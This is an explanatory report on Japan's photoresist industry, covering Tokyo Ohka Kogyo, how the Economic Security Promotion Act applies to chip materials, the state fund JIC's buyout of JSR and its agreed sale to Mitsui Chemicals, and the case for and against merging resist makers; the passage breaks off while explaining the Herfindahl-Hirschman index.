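# Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Japan's economic security policy for photoresists

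## Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and the Economic Security Promotion Act

Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK) is a Japanese chemical company that makes photoresist, or resist, the light-sensitive coating that chip factories use to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. It started in 1936 as a research laboratory and in 1968 became the first Japanese company to make and sell resist for semiconductors. Until then, Japan's chipmakers had imported all their resist, mostly from Kodak, according to the journalist Hiroyuki Tamiya's *世界シェア25％！ 東京応化工業が半導体｢EUVフォトレジスト｣で独走する理由* (2025).

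Other countries now depend on Japan for resist. Five Japanese companies supply about nine-tenths of the world's total, and Japan's government treats chip materials as a matter of national security. Its main supply-chain law, the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 (the Act), lets ministers subsidise companies that make essential goods. The Act deals with goods that Japan might fail to get from abroad, so it is not obvious how far it applies to a company like TOK.

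### Photoresist and its makers

A chip factory coats a wafer with a thin film of resist and projects light onto it in the pattern of a mask, a plate bearing the circuit design. The light chemically changes the resist where it lands. A developer fluid then washes away either the exposed or the unexposed parts, and the remaining resist protects the wafer beneath it while the factory etches the bare areas. The factory repeats this cycle tens to hundreds of times, according to the chip guidelines of Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), *半導体に係る安定供給確保を図るための取組方針* (2023).

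ArF resist responds to 193-nanometre light from argon fluoride lasers and is used for many layers of both older and advanced chips. EUV resist responds to 13.5-nanometre extreme ultraviolet light, which is used to pattern the finest layers of advanced chips. Each EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of an ArF photon, so the same dose of energy contains about a fourteenth as many photons. With fewer photons, random differences in where they land produce ragged or broken lines. The main ingredient of both resists is usually a light-sensitive polymer, as described in Chemical Online's *Mitsubishi Chemical Group Expands Production Of Its Lithomax Photosensitive Polymers* (2024), though a newer EUV resist uses metal compounds instead.

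A factory cannot swap one maker's resist for another's at short notice. Engineers set the exposure dose, baking temperature and etching recipe around a particular formula, so changing the resist means redoing that work and checking that the finished chips still function. METI says the quality of chip materials in general can differ so much between makers that a buyer will struggle to find an identical product elsewhere.

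The main Japanese makers are TOK, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical, Sumitomo Chemical and Fujifilm. The table gives the shares that Tamiya reported on 28 November 2025. The second and third rows are calculated by subtraction from his figure of about 90% for the five companies combined.

| Maker | Share of the world resist market |
|---|---|
| TOK | 25% (first) |
| The other four Japanese makers together | about 65% |
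| All other makers | about 10% |

Some other rankings put JSR first. Makers of ArF and EUV resists rank higher by sales value than by volume, because these resists cost far more per litre than those for older chips. A ranking for EUV resist alone can differ again, and the order may change from year to year. Tamiya's 25% covers resist as a whole, so it does not show who leads in any one type.

TOK's resist plants in Japan include Koriyama, in Fukushima Prefecture. It has made high-purity chemicals at Aso, in Kumamoto Prefecture, since 1984. In 2024 it finished a second site in nearby Kikuchi to serve Kyushu's growing chip industry, and that site is now running, according to Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *Notice Regarding the Commencement of Operations at the Aso Kumamoto Site*. In South Korea, TOK held a completion ceremony on 15 September 2026 for a 101 billion won (US$73.1 million) plant in Pyeongtaek,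 according to Cheng's *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea* (2026). TOK had signed the agreement for the plant with Gyeonggi Province in April 2023, and Asia Business Daily's *'Japan Business Trip' Kim Dong-yeon* identified its product as photoresist. TrendForce's *Japan Ramps Up Photoresist Investment for 2nm Chips* (2025) also mentions a plan for a ¥20 billion resist plant in South Korea, which may well be a separate project because that figure is much higher than the cost of the Pyeongtaek plant.

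### Autonomy and indispensability

Japan's economic security policy has two distinct aims. Strategic autonomy means making Japan less dependent on other countries for essential goods, while strategic indispensability means keeping other countries dependent on goods that Japan makes. Helium, which Japan has to import, concerns only autonomy. Photoresist mostly concerns indispensability, because foreign chip factories would have few other suppliers if the Japanese makers stopped shipping.

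One subsidy can serve both autonomy and indispensability, but only autonomy has a stopping point, which Japan reaches once it can supply its own factories through a crisis. Indispensability lasts only as long as Japanese makers stay ahead of foreign ones. The aim of indispensability also makes a plant like the one in Pyeongtaek harder to judge, because the plant ties South Korean customers more closely to TOK but puts production, and perhaps some know-how, outside Japan. In 2023, METI worried that governments' competition for chip factories would also pull the development work of Japan's materials and equipment makers abroad.

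In its Q&A for applicants, *計画申請等に関するQ＆A* (2025), METI says the Act's chip support is meant to secure both autonomy and indispensability, but the law itself has a narrower purpose.

### How the Act works

Article 7 of the Act, in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Promotion of Ensuring National Security Through Integrated Implementation* (2022), sets the test for a "specified critical product", the category whose makers may apply for support. It has four parts:

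- People need the product to survive, or daily life or the economy widely depends on it.
- Japan relies excessively on the outside for the product, or for what goes into making it, or is likely to.
- Action from outside could therefore endanger the state and its citizens.
- Measures to secure the supply are particularly necessary to prevent that.

The Cabinet designated semiconductors and ten other products on 20 December 2022, and the order took effect three days later, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *特定重要物資に関する取組の方向性について* (2023). METI justified designating semiconductors by citing Japan's reliance on imports, which made up about 79% of supply in 2018 and came mainly from Taiwan, China and the United States.

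A company that wants support writes a supply plan setting out what it will make, the schedule, the cost and financing, and how it will protect information about the project. It must consult METI before filing and file within a set window. The fourth window ran from 16 May to 16 June 2025. METI takes advice from outside experts, and the minister consults the prime minister and other ministries before approving a plan.

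METI's first requirement is normally at least ¥30 billion of capital investment, because it intends the money for projects too large for private companies alone. A smaller project in chip materials can still qualify if it raises the company's production capacity in Japan by 30% or more, or if it creates capacity in Japan to replace at least 30% of what the company buys from abroad. If a company makes an ingredient for those materials, the ingredient must also determine how the material performs and be hard to replace, and the company needs objective evidence that a loss of supply is likely and pressing. METI accepts evidence such as large foreign subsidies or foreign rivals that are visibly catching up.

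The main support is a grant paid through NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial technology. It covers up to one third of the investment, with no fixed ceiling in yen. A company can combine the grant with a "two-step" loan, in which the state-owned Japan Finance Corporation lends to a designated bank and the bank lends to the company. That bank is the Development Bank of Japan (DBJ), which also helped to finance the purchase of JSR. The loans are for projects that need at least ¥5 billion. They run for five years or more, normally alongside private lending. The Act also provides for interest subsidies, and for investment and credit insurance for smaller companies. Other METI programmes pay for research and development, so it does not qualify under the chip rules unless it concerns the recycling of raw materials.

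In return the company takes on duties that last well beyond construction:

- It must keep producing for ten years from the date when the planned capacity is ready.
- It reports to the minister every year, and needs approval in advance for any significant change of plan.
- In a shortage the government can ask it to raise output, though it need not hold spare capacity in readiness.
- It must restrict access to its core technology, obtain confidentiality pledges from the staff who handle it and bind its suppliers in a similar way. Group companies that receive the technology come under the same rules.
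- It must consult METI before certain transfers of technology to other companies or countries.

If the company does not carry out the plan, the minister can withdraw approval and METI may demand the money back. Companies can also amend their plans. The wafer maker SUMCO dropped a planned factory in favour of new equipment at its existing plants, and METI approved the change in March 2026 with a different maximum subsidy, according to Evertiq's *SUMCO shifts strategy from new fab to equipment upgrades* (2026).

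The duty to consult on technology transfers would probably affect TOK most, since it makes photoresist in South Korea. A grant for a plant in Japan could give METI a say in what technology TOK shares with its Korean plant.

Articles 29 and 30 cover competition and trade. Under Article 29, when companies in the same industry seek approval, the minister may have to ask for the opinion of the Japan Fair Trade Commission, the competition authority. METI gives joint production by leading companies as an example and warns that the review will then take longer. This consultation does not exempt the companies from competition law. Article 9 also requires joint plans to preserve proper competition with the rest of the industry and not to unjustly harm consumers or related businesses. Two large resist makers seeking state money for a shared plant would have to meet these conditions, which might be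 difficult because five companies hold 90% of the market.

Article 30 allows the minister to call for an investigation under Japan's customs tariff law without waiting for a complaint from industry. METI intends it for cases where dumping or improper market intervention by another country may be hurting Japanese producers. The provision could matter for photoresists if subsidised foreign makers began to undercut Japanese makers in Japan.

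### Whether resist qualifies

The Cabinet designated chips under Article 7, and Article 9 is open to makers of the materials that a designated product needs. A resist maker therefore does not need to show that Japan depends on imported resist, because Japan's dependence on imported chips is enough. This matters because resist alone seems a poor fit for Article 7, since Japan leads the world in making it.

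METI still had to justify spending money on materials in which Japan is strong. In 2023 it argued that world demand for chips is growing and that keeping up will take far more investment than in the past. If Japanese makers do not invest, METI argued, they will lose their edge, and Japan may end up relying on foreign suppliers. Because this is a forecast, the argument depends on the words "or likely to" in Article 7. It is plausible, but the same argument could be made for almost any leading industry with foreign rivals. In practice it lets METI use a law about dependence on foreign suppliers to pursue indispensability.

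METI's definitions almost certainly cover photoresist. They define chip materials as goods used to manufacture finished chips, and the components of those goods, if a maker has processed them specifically for chip production. A supply-chain chart from METI (2024) lists photoresist among the materials and resist polymer and photosensitive agents among the inputs. The definitions exclude raw chemicals that have not been processed for chips, apart from a few, including helium and yellow phosphorus.

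TOK does not appear in METI's list of approved plans, *経済安全保障推進法に基づく認定供給確保計画一覧*, which covers approvals up to 30 April 2025 and contains 24 plans for chips. By 19 May 2026 there were 27, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *第５回サプライチェーン強靱化に関する検討会合 議事のポイント・検討会合資料* (2026), and one of the newer plans belongs to the chemical company DIC. TOK could therefore have been approved after April 2025, but there is no sign that it was.

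The closest comparison is Toyo Gosei, which makes ingredients for resist. METI approved its plan on 29 November 2024. The company will raise output of photosensitive agents and polymers for advanced resists to 1.4 times the 2024 level, and expand its supply of high-purity solvents to match, at three plants in Chiba and Hyogo prefectures. METI's *供給確保計画の概要* (2024) puts the cost at about ¥21.1 billion and the maximum subsidy at about ¥7 billion. Two of the plants are due to start supply in September 2027 and the third in April 2029. In its *助成金交付決定に関するお知らせ* (2024), Toyo Gosei assigned the spending to its next medium-term plan and expected no effect on that year's results.

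Toyo Gosei's project falls short of ¥30 billion, so it presumably qualified under the exception for a 30% rise in capacity. Other chemical makers' plans fit the same pattern. DIC's plan, in METI's *供給確保計画の概要* (2025), costs about ¥9 billion, with up to ¥3 billion from the state, and raises capacity for chip-grade epoxy resin by about 59%. Mitsubishi Chemical's plan costs about ¥11.1 billion, with up to ¥3.7 billion from the state, and raises capacity by about 35%. Mitsubishi Chemical also makes resist polymer, but its approved chip plan, in METI's *供給確保計画の概要* (2024), is for quartz powder. ARC Watching's *半導体材料の開発、増設加速* (2024) reports that in June 2024 the company announced plans to more than double its ArF polymer capacity and to mass-produce EUV polymer for the first time.

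The Act has therefore funded the resist supply chain one step upstream of TOK, where the case for autonomy is also strongest. METI considers Japan competitive in many chip materials but partly dependent on imports when inputs further up the chain are counted. In its later *製造基盤強化レポート* (2026), METI warned that chemicals in general were becoming a weak point, with the crude oil used to make them coming from the Middle East.

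The reason TOK has no plan of its own can only be inferred. It may never have applied, and its recent projects would have fitted the scheme poorly. The support is for production in Japan, which rules out Pyeongtaek. METI also does not subsidise investments that a company made public before approval, and TOK announced its Kikuchi site in 2023. A new or enlarged resist plant in Japan that TOK had not yet announced could qualify if it were big enough or added 30% to TOK's domestic capacity.

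Recent policy leans towards broader support. The 2026 report proposed extending it to general-purpose chemicals essential to important products. METI argued that Japan's edge in materials and equipment comes from makers adjusting their products to one another, and that Japan could lose that edge if it loses its manufacturing base. In April 2026, a member of METI's advisory council complained that Japan fails to make good use of its indispensability and suggested a counterpart to the European Union's instrument against economic coercion, which goes much further than subsidising factories (METI, *経済安全保障政策に係るアップデート*, 2026). The more modest May 2026 revision of the chip guidelines relaxed the size rule for microcontrollers and analogue chips whose makers bring production back to Japan, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's summary.

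Japan's official semiconductor sales target has little to do with resist. METI's 2023 target was for companies that make chips in Japan to reach more than ¥15 trillion in annual sales by 2030. JEITA, the electronics industry association, expected a new target of ¥40 trillion by 2040, according to its *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略* (2026). Japan could reach either figure even if its resist makers lost market share abroad.

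### Other public money and foreign investors

TOK has no known research grants or regional subsidies, but some may have been missed because ministries and prefectures publish such awards in many separate places. Its rival JSR has had support outside the Act. METI's *サプライチェーン対策のための国内投資促進事業費補助金（３次公募）採択事業者一覧* (2022) lists a JSR subsidiary in Saga Prefecture among the recipients of subsidies for investment in Japan.

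A separate law, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, requires foreign investors to notify the government before acquiring certain stakes in Japanese companies, and allows ministers to object. According to METI, reviewers consider the effect on Japan's production and technology base, the risk of technology leaks, and the security of supply in peacetime and in emergencies. They also consider the investor's record and who controls it. A bid for a leading resist maker would raise nearly all of these points, although TOK's classification under the screening rules is unconfirmed. The government used this power on 22 April 2026, when two ministers formally recommended that an Asian private equity fund abandon its purchase of a Japanese machine-tool maker.

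A bill to tighten the screening passed the lower house on 14 May 2026 and was before the upper house at the end of that month. It would cover indirect takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a majority of the votes in a foreign company that already holds a stake in a Japanese one. It would also let the government act against some investments that required no notice when they were made but later came to threaten national security.

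The Act now has a role in takeovers. Parliament amended it on 10 June 2026, and the new supply rules must take effect within six months of promulgation on 17 June, according to the Cabinet Office's *経済安全保障推進法等の改正概要（サプライチェーン強靱化）について* (2026). When a company that makes a specified critical product or its materials is closing, selling or moving a business, the minister will be able to ask those involved for information and urge the company to submit a supply plan. That could apply to TOK even without an approved plan. Under a stronger provision, the minister will be able to ask the parties concerned to cooperate if an approved plan is at risk. Draft guidelines from the Cabinet Secretariat give the example of asking a bidder for a company with an approved plan to delay or drop its offer. These requests do not have the force of an order. Because TOK has no approved plan, the stronger provision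 could protect it only as a supplier. A chipmaker with an approved plan could ask the minister to step in if it expected a sale of TOK to disrupt that plan.

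## How the state bought JSR and agreed to sell it

None of these powers lets the government own a resist maker, but the state gained control of one in April 2024, when Japan Investment Corporation (JIC), a state-backed fund that METI oversees, bought TOK's rival JSR for about ¥904 billion. In November 2026 JIC agreed to sell JSR to Mitsui Chemicals, a private Japanese company. Neither deal relied on the Act. JIC bought JSR partly to bring about mergers among Japan's chip-materials makers, but has not merged it with any other resist maker.

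### JIC and its money

JIC invests in Japanese companies through private funds or its own subsidiaries. One subsidiary, JIC Capital, has handled the large buyouts since 2020. It pursues a financial return alongside policy aims such as making Japanese industry more competitive abroad, according to the offer document JSR (2024) published when the purchase began.

Some of JIC's money comes from the state's industrial investment account, which the finance ministry runs. JIC has asked the account for capital equal to 30% of the sums it invests, a ratio based on average losses in past financial crises. JIC presumably borrows much of the rest. The capital is meant to absorb losses, and 30% may be too little. JIC (2026) used five years of Japanese share indices to model its portfolio of about ¥1.35 trillion and found roughly a one-in-twenty chance of losing at least ¥456 billion, or 34% of the portfolio.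 It now wants to set its capital based on the risk of its investments.

JIC bought JSR through a ¥200 billion main fund and a ¥900 billion co-investment fund. JIC decided in October 2022, a month before JSR approached it, to enlarge the co-investment fund to that size because large deals were becoming more common in Japan, according to JIC (2025).

JIC's board, which includes outside directors, must approve any investment that would raise JIC's exposure to a single deal above ¥100 billion. The board weighs the policy case, the likely return and the effect on JIC's whole portfolio. After the investment, the board receives a report roughly once a quarter or more often, and METI receives one about as often. JIC presented its approach to large deals to a finance ministry council on 21 June 2023, five days before it announced the purchase of JSR.

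### What kind of purchase it was

JIC's purchase of JSR was closer to an ordinary private-equity buyout, in which a fund buys a company, changes it and sells it, than to a nationalisation or a rescue. JIC's basic policy was to return JSR to the stock market once it had grown. In a nationalisation, the state takes over a company to keep it, often by law and whether or not the owners agree. In a rescue, the state puts money into a company that might otherwise fail.

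The purchase resembled a nationalisation in some ways. JIC's two funds ended up with all the votes and took JSR off the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and JIC planned to squeeze out any shareholders who had not sold. The government had also helped to fund JSR at its start in 1957, to make synthetic rubber in Japan, and the company became fully private only in 1969. But JSR started the talks with JIC, and its board supported the offer. JIC would have bought nothing if shareholders had offered it less than two-thirds of the shares.

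When JIC announced the deal, JSR was expanding its production of advanced resist, and JIC paid 34.5% more than the last market price. The deal then had little in common with a rescue such as that of Renesas, a chipmaker formed from the semiconductor businesses of Mitsubishi Electric, Hitachi and NEC. INCJ, a fund that JIC now owns, invested in Renesas in 2012 to make it profitable. The JSR deal came to look more like a rescue after the purchase, when JSR made a large loss, changed its chief executive and began selling businesses.

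### From JSR's approach to the delisting

JSR approached JIC Capital in mid-November 2022. It argued that chipmakers and equipment makers were growing larger and could bargain harder with their suppliers. Foreign materials makers had merged on a large scale while Japanese ones had not. JSR had a low share in some chip materials, including those for packaging finished chips, and did not sell others. It wanted a wider range of products and more money, staff and technology, and thought "bolder industry restructuring" was the way to get them.

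JSR believed that a listed company would struggle to do this, because shareholders might resist investments or mergers that reduced profits for several years. It also considered selling to a private-equity fund or an industrial buyer, issuing new shares to an outside investor, and making no change. It preferred JIC because a government-affiliated fund could mediate between rival companies and hold its investment for longer. JIC also owned no competing business, which JSR expected to make regulatory approval of later mergers easier.

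JIC said its two main purposes were to free JSR from short-term pressure on its results and to create an opportunity to reorganise the industry. Neither purpose required the state to keep JSR, and both were only indirectly about securing supply, since a more competitive JSR might sell most of its resist abroad. JSR did mention the Act in its reasoning, but as one reason to expect the market for chip materials to grow.

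JIC sent a non-binding proposal on 22 February 2023 and examined JSR's business and accounts from mid-March to early May. On 1 June it offered ¥4,200 a share. JSR asked for more, and JIC raised the price to ¥4,285, then ¥4,340 and finally ¥4,350, which JSR accepted on 19 June. The final price was less than 4% above the first offer. JIC announced the deal on 26 June, and JSR's board recommended it to shareholders the same day in the company's *Announcement of Opinion on Scheduled Commencement of the Tender Offer* (2023). At ¥4,350 each, JSR's roughly 207.8 million shares cost about ¥904 billion.

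The buyer was a new company, JICC-02, that JIC Capital created for the purpose. It planned to raise the money in three ways:

- JIC's two funds would buy its ordinary shares.
- Mizuho Bank and the state-owned DBJ would buy preferred shares without votes.
- The same two banks would lend to it, with its own shares and its JSR shares as security.

JICC-02 was to absorb JSR after the purchase, and the merged company now uses JSR's name. The loans used to buy JSR therefore became JSR's debts. This is common in buyouts, but it makes JIC's profit harder to calculate.

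JIC bought JSR through a tender offer, a public offer to buy a company's shares from all its shareholders at a stated price. It could not open the offer until competition authorities had cleared the deal. In June 2023, JIC expected to need clearance in Japan, China, South Korea and Taiwan, and perhaps in Vietnam, Israel and Singapore, according to JSR (2023). It hoped to open the offer in late December.

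A Chinese review delayed JIC's purchase of JSR. JIC filed in China on 14 September 2023, and on 19 December it announced that the review was still unfinished. On 22 January 2024 China raised the threshold above which companies must report a deal, and the purchase no longer reached it. JIC withdrew its filing on 19 February, and the purchase went ahead without Chinese approval. The tender offer ran from 19 March to 16 April 2024, and JSR left the stock exchange on 25 June.

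### JSR under JIC

In the year to March 2025, its first under JIC, JSR made a net loss of ¥217.7 billion on sales of ¥405 billion. JIC reported that write-downs, mainly in the life-science business, accounted for ¥157.6 billion of the loss and restructuring for ¥12 billion. Another ¥40.5 billion came mostly from the accounting for the buyout. A buyer that pays more than a company's book value has to assign part of the excess to assets such as technology and customer relationships, then charge that amount against profit over several years.

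Neither the write-downs nor the buyout charges took cash out of JSR that year, but the write-downs meant the life-science business was worth much less than JSR's accounts had shown. In March 2024 the offer document described it as a core business with high growth ahead, and JIC said it would support JSR's plans for it. By July 2025 JIC classed it as non-core. JIC had spent about two months examining JSR before making its offer, so it either missed the problem or expected to fix it.

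Meanwhile, JSR's chip-materials business made a record profit. JIC put core operating profit, which excludes one-off items, at ¥43.1 billion for chip materials and ¥0.2 billion for JSR as a whole, because losses in the other businesses offset almost all of the chip-materials profit.

Eric Johnson, who had led JSR through the buyout, stepped down as chief executive in March 2025, and Tetsuro Hori replaced him in April. In October 2025, JSR sold its diagnostics business to the chemical company Tokuyama and agreed to sell its bioprocess business to the German company Merck. The Merck sale closed in March 2026. The bioprocess business included products for purifying antibody drugs, according to JSR's *Regarding the Transfer of the Bioprocess Materials Business* (2025). JSR kept its contract drug research and manufacturing businesses, though it still classes them as non-core. It also transferred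 part of its remaining original rubber trade, rubber logistics and sales to the electronics industry, to ENEOS Materials, according to JSR (2026).

In the year to March 2026 JSR made a net profit of ¥60.7 billion on sales of ¥440.7 billion, and core operating profit rose to ¥62.3 billion. JIC credits growth in electronic materials and the clean-up of life sciences. The rise in core operating profit is better evidence of a recovery than the net profit, which probably overstates the year's performance somewhat. Net profit was nearly as large as core operating profit even after interest and tax, so one-off gains, perhaps from selling businesses, may have raised it.

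JIC achieved no horizontal merger, which is a merger between competitors, such as two resist makers. The only acquisition it lists for JSR is Yamanaka Hutech, a maker of high-purity chemicals for chip production, which JSR bought in August 2024. That was an adjacent merger, between companies that sell different products to the same customers. In July 2025 JIC said that JSR would prioritize its own growth for the time being, but that JIC still aimed to relist JSR as part of a wider restructuring of the industry.

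State-backed ownership did not keep all of JSR's advanced production in Japan either. JSR is building a plant in South Korea to make metal-oxide resist, the newer EUV resist based on metal compounds. Its American subsidiary Inpria develops the material. Like TOK, JSR chose to make some of its resist near its Korean customers.

### The sale to Mitsui Chemicals

JIC agreed to sell JSR to an industrial buyer instead of listing it again. *Mitsui Chemicals Eyes Acquisition of JSR for Over 1 T. Yen* (2026) reported Mitsui Chemicals' interest on 4 November 2026. The company confirmed the same day that it was considering a purchase but said it had not made a decision. It signed the agreement on 9 November. The deal would be the largest acquisition in the history of Japan's chemical industry, according to Jiji Press's *(Update) Mitsui Chemicals Announces Deal to Acquire JSR* (2026).

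The price is ¥1.84 trillion, made up of ¥1,392.1 billion for JSR's shares and ¥447.9 billion in debt and similar liabilities that JSR is expected to have at completion, according to 日本時事新聞's *三井化学、JSRを1兆8400億円で買収へ 政投銀と共同出資、27年度下期の完了目指す* (2026). The final price may change with JSR's finances at completion. JIC's co-investment fund holds 93% of the voting rights that Mitsui is buying, and the main fund holds 7%. Mitsui also plans to buy the preferred shares held by Mizuho and DBJ, on terms to be agreed separately with each bank.

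DBJ will put ¥200 billion into the purchase, about 14% of the equity value. It will receive ordinary shares and then exchange them for non-voting preferred shares, leaving Mitsui with all the votes. The state will therefore keep money in JSR without controlling it. Separately, NEDO selected Mitsui in April 2026 for a public subsidy to develop manufacturing technology for advanced chips, according to Mitsui Chemicals (2026).

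Mitsui expects to complete the deal between October 2027 and March 2028, once it has cleared competition and foreign-investment reviews in Japan and abroad. It has warned that it cannot predict exactly how long the reviews will take. Mitsui may have to file in China, even though JIC in the end did not. China's filing thresholds depend on the companies' sales, and Mitsui, unlike JIC, is an industrial group with large sales of its own.

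Several operating companies made proposals for JSR, but JIC has not named them. Resonac, another Japanese maker of chip materials, had argued publicly for buying JSR, though whether it made a formal bid is unconfirmed. JIC said it chose Mitsui partly on financial grounds. It also expected JSR to gain a wider range of products and faster research under Mitsui, and hoped the sale would lead to further restructuring of the industry.

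The hope for a wider product range has some basis, because Mitsui leads the world in pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off the masks used in chip printing, and in a protective tape used in later stages of chipmaking. It plans to sell these alongside JSR's resists. It aims to add ¥40 billion to annual profit by the year to March 2036, half from higher sales and half from cutting costs, for example by combining head offices, laboratories and foreign sites. This too is an adjacent merger, because Mitsui's main chip products do not compete with JSR's resists.

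Further restructuring may have to wait, because Mitsui is borrowing heavily to buy JSR. It will pay with ¥1.64 trillion in short-term bank loans and money from DBJ. The price is about 16 times JSR's expected annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). Mitsui expects its own net debt to exceed four times its EBITDA. It plans to issue up to ¥150 billion of shares, raise ¥300 billion of subordinated finance and dispose of at least ¥350 billion of assets, possibly including JSR's remaining life-science businesses.

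Mitsui has also suspended large acquisitions until its debt falls. It aims to get the ratio below four within three years of completion and below three after five years. On that schedule, Mitsui might not make another large purchase until 2032 or 2033. A rival could still combine its resist business with JSR's through a joint venture or a share exchange, but Mitsui would find it hard to buy a rival outright.

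### Why the rise in price is not the state's profit

JSR's shares cost about ¥903.8 billion in 2024, and the 2026 agreement values them at ¥1,392.1 billion, which is ¥488.3 billion (54%) more. The two figures measure different things, so the difference is not a measure of the state's profit.

Mizuho and DBJ supplied part of the ¥903.8 billion alongside JIC's funds. The loans then became JSR's debt, and the 2026 equity value is what remains after subtracting JSR's debt. JIC's return on the money it invested therefore differs from the change in the value of the whole company.

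The table shows how much this could matter under a hypothetical split of the funding, in which JIC's funds paid ¥500 billion, the banks bought ¥100 billion of preferred shares, and loans covered the remaining ¥303.8 billion. It leaves out fees, tax, interest on JIC's own borrowing and any money JIC put in or took out later.

| Way of counting | Calculation (¥ billion) | Result (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|
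| Simple difference in share value | 1,392.1 − 903.8 | 488.3 |
| JIC's gain if its funds receive the whole equity value | 1,392.1 − 500 | 892.1 |
| JIC's gain if ¥100 billion of it goes to the banks' preferred shares | 1,292.1 − 500 | 792.1 |

On these assumptions, JIC would gain far more than the simple difference. The table shows two versions of the gain because it is unclear whether the ¥1,392.1 billion covers the banks' preferred shares. If JIC's funds paid more of the original price and the banks less, the gain would be smaller.

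The state's gain also differs from JIC's because the state owns DBJ, so ¥200 billion of the price would move from one public institution to another. The state as a whole would receive at most ¥1,192.1 billion for the shares from outside sources, and would hold a new investment in JSR that could rise or fall in value. DBJ may also have earned interest and dividends on the money it put into the first purchase.

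Comparing prices per share would be even more misleading, because Mitsui is buying shares in the former JICC-02, which issued its own shares when it raised money to buy JSR. Mitsui is buying about 102 million ordinary shares. If they account for the whole equity value, the price is roughly ¥13,600 each, more than three times the ¥4,350 that JIC paid for each JSR share. JIC will receive nothing from Mitsui until the deal closes, in October 2027 at the earliest.

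## Whether Japan's resist makers should merge

JIC bought JSR partly to reorganise Japan's chip-materials industry, which JSR's chief executive at the time, Eric Johnson, also wanted. The reorganisation could involve a horizontal merger, such as one between JSR and TOK, or an adjacent one, such as Mitsui's purchase of JSR. Some of the arguments for a horizontal merger, and most of the objections to it, do not apply to an adjacent one.

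### The case for merging

The argument for merging is that a merged Japanese company would compete better than several separate ones. Resist becomes more expensive to develop with each generation of chips, and Japan's makers duplicate much of the work. Their customers and foreign rivals have also grown larger.

When JIC announced its purchase of JSR, Johnson called the pressure to spend on plant and research "intense" (Kohli, 2023, *Government-backed fund to acquire Japan's JSR for $6.3B*). *Trends in High-End Photoresists* (Murashige, 2023), an analysis for Mizuho Bank, which helped finance the purchase, describes the sources of this pressure. In a newer type of polymer resist, makers bond the light-sensitive ingredient to the polymer so that it spreads more evenly, and each of these ingredients needs its own reaction vessel to keep out impurities. An EUV machine for testing the finished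 resist costs tens of billions of yen, so Japanese makers were flying samples to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Belgian research institute imec.

A merged company could spread these costs over more sales, but resist makers can also share equipment without merging. Murashige suggested that they work with the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus and the American chipmaker Micron, which both planned to install EUV machines in Japan with state support.

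Johnson told a news conference that Japan had many capable makers but that "all of us are spending money redundantly", according to TelecomLead's *Japan-backed fund JIC to buy chip materials maker JSR for $6.4 bn*. Some of the spending is surely redundant, though it is unclear how much. But the makers are not all developing the same thing. In 2023, Murashige could not tell which kind of resist would become standard for the next chips. The candidates included polymer resists with the bonded ingredient, JSR's liquid metal-oxide resist, a metal-oxide resist that the American equipment maker Lam Research deposits as a vapour, and a polymer from the Japanese company Zeon whose main chain breaks on exposure. Until the standard is known, separate research programmes partly protect against backing the wrong resist. A merged company could continue several programmes, but it would then save less money.

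Customers and foreign rivals have grown. Murashige cited Germany's Merck, which bought Versum Materials in 2019, and America's Entegris, which bought CMC Materials in a deal he dated to 2021. Neither deal joined two leading resist makers. Both mainly widened the buyer's range of chip materials, so they are better precedents for a resist maker merging with a maker of other chip materials than for two resist makers merging. Size is only one source of bargaining power. Murashige acknowledged that Japan's materials makers had stayed small and very profitable because their products were hard to match.

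JIC said that reorganisation would make Japan's chip-materials industry more competitive abroad, and in June 2026 it still gave this as its reason for investing in JSR. JSR did not merge with a rival under JIC's ownership, so the idea was not tested. Johnson's successor, Tetsuro Hori, said before taking over in 2025 that JSR was not ready to make acquisitions and had to repair its life-science business first, according to Reuters' *JSR's incoming CEO signals focus on finances, retreat from sector M&A ambitions*.

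Of these points, only duplicated research is a reason for resist makers to merge specifically with each other. A resist maker could get more money, more bargaining power and a wider range of products by joining almost any large materials company.

### What a horizontal merger could cost

Murashige also made the case against merging. Japanese companies came late to resist and overtook foreign makers while competing fiercely with one another. He warned that if a merger eased that competition, they might focus on improving existing products for existing customers and miss a new technology, giving foreign makers an opening.

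Recent history fits this view. In 2023 the brokerage Nomura ranked JSR and Shin-Etsu well ahead in the older ArF resist, but TOK was winning business in the newer EUV resist from leading customers in South Korea and Taiwan, according to TelecomLead. This single case does not show that rivalry caused TOK's success, and a merger of two companies would still leave three other large Japanese makers in the market.

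EUV resist has fewer competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production* counts three big Japanese suppliers, and the business magazine FACTA's *シェアトップ／快進撃続く「東京応化工業」揺さぶるJSRの「MOR」* (2026) calls TOK and JSR the top two. A merger between TOK and JSR would cut the most duplicated research, but it would also reduce competition the most.

A merger intended to protect Japan's position could also weaken it by leading customers to look for suppliers abroad. Chipmakers commonly try to approve a second supplier for any essential material. Suppose a factory buys most of its EUV resist from TOK and keeps JSR as the approved alternative. If TOK and JSR merged, the factory would have only one supplier and a reason to find another. It might choose Shin-Etsu, but it might also help a South Korean or American company improve its resist. Approving a new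 resist is slow, so the merged company could keep the business for several years before losing it.

A single maker would also be a single point of failure. A contaminated batch, a cyberattack or a shortage of one ingredient could interrupt supplies that now come from two independent companies. A merged company could reduce this risk by keeping both sets of plants and suppliers, but it would then give up part of the savings that justified the merger. Japan's own chip factories would share the risk, so a merger could increase strategic indispensability but reduce strategic autonomy.

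Competition authorities abroad could block the merger or attach conditions to it. A Chinese review delayed JIC's purchase of JSR even though JIC owned no competing business. A merger of two resist makers would remove a competitor, and authorities in South Korea and Taiwan would probably hear objections from Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC. China is also a large buyer. Murashige put Japan's resist exports to China at 16,000 tonnes a year over the previous decade, using a trade category that also covers some other photographic chemicals. Chinese regulators might demand that the merged company promise to keep supplying China, and it could struggle to keep that promise if Japan tightened its export controls.

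### Measuring the loss of competition

Competition authorities often start with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, they square each company's percentage share of a market and add the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market divided equally among five companies scores 2,000. When companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*.

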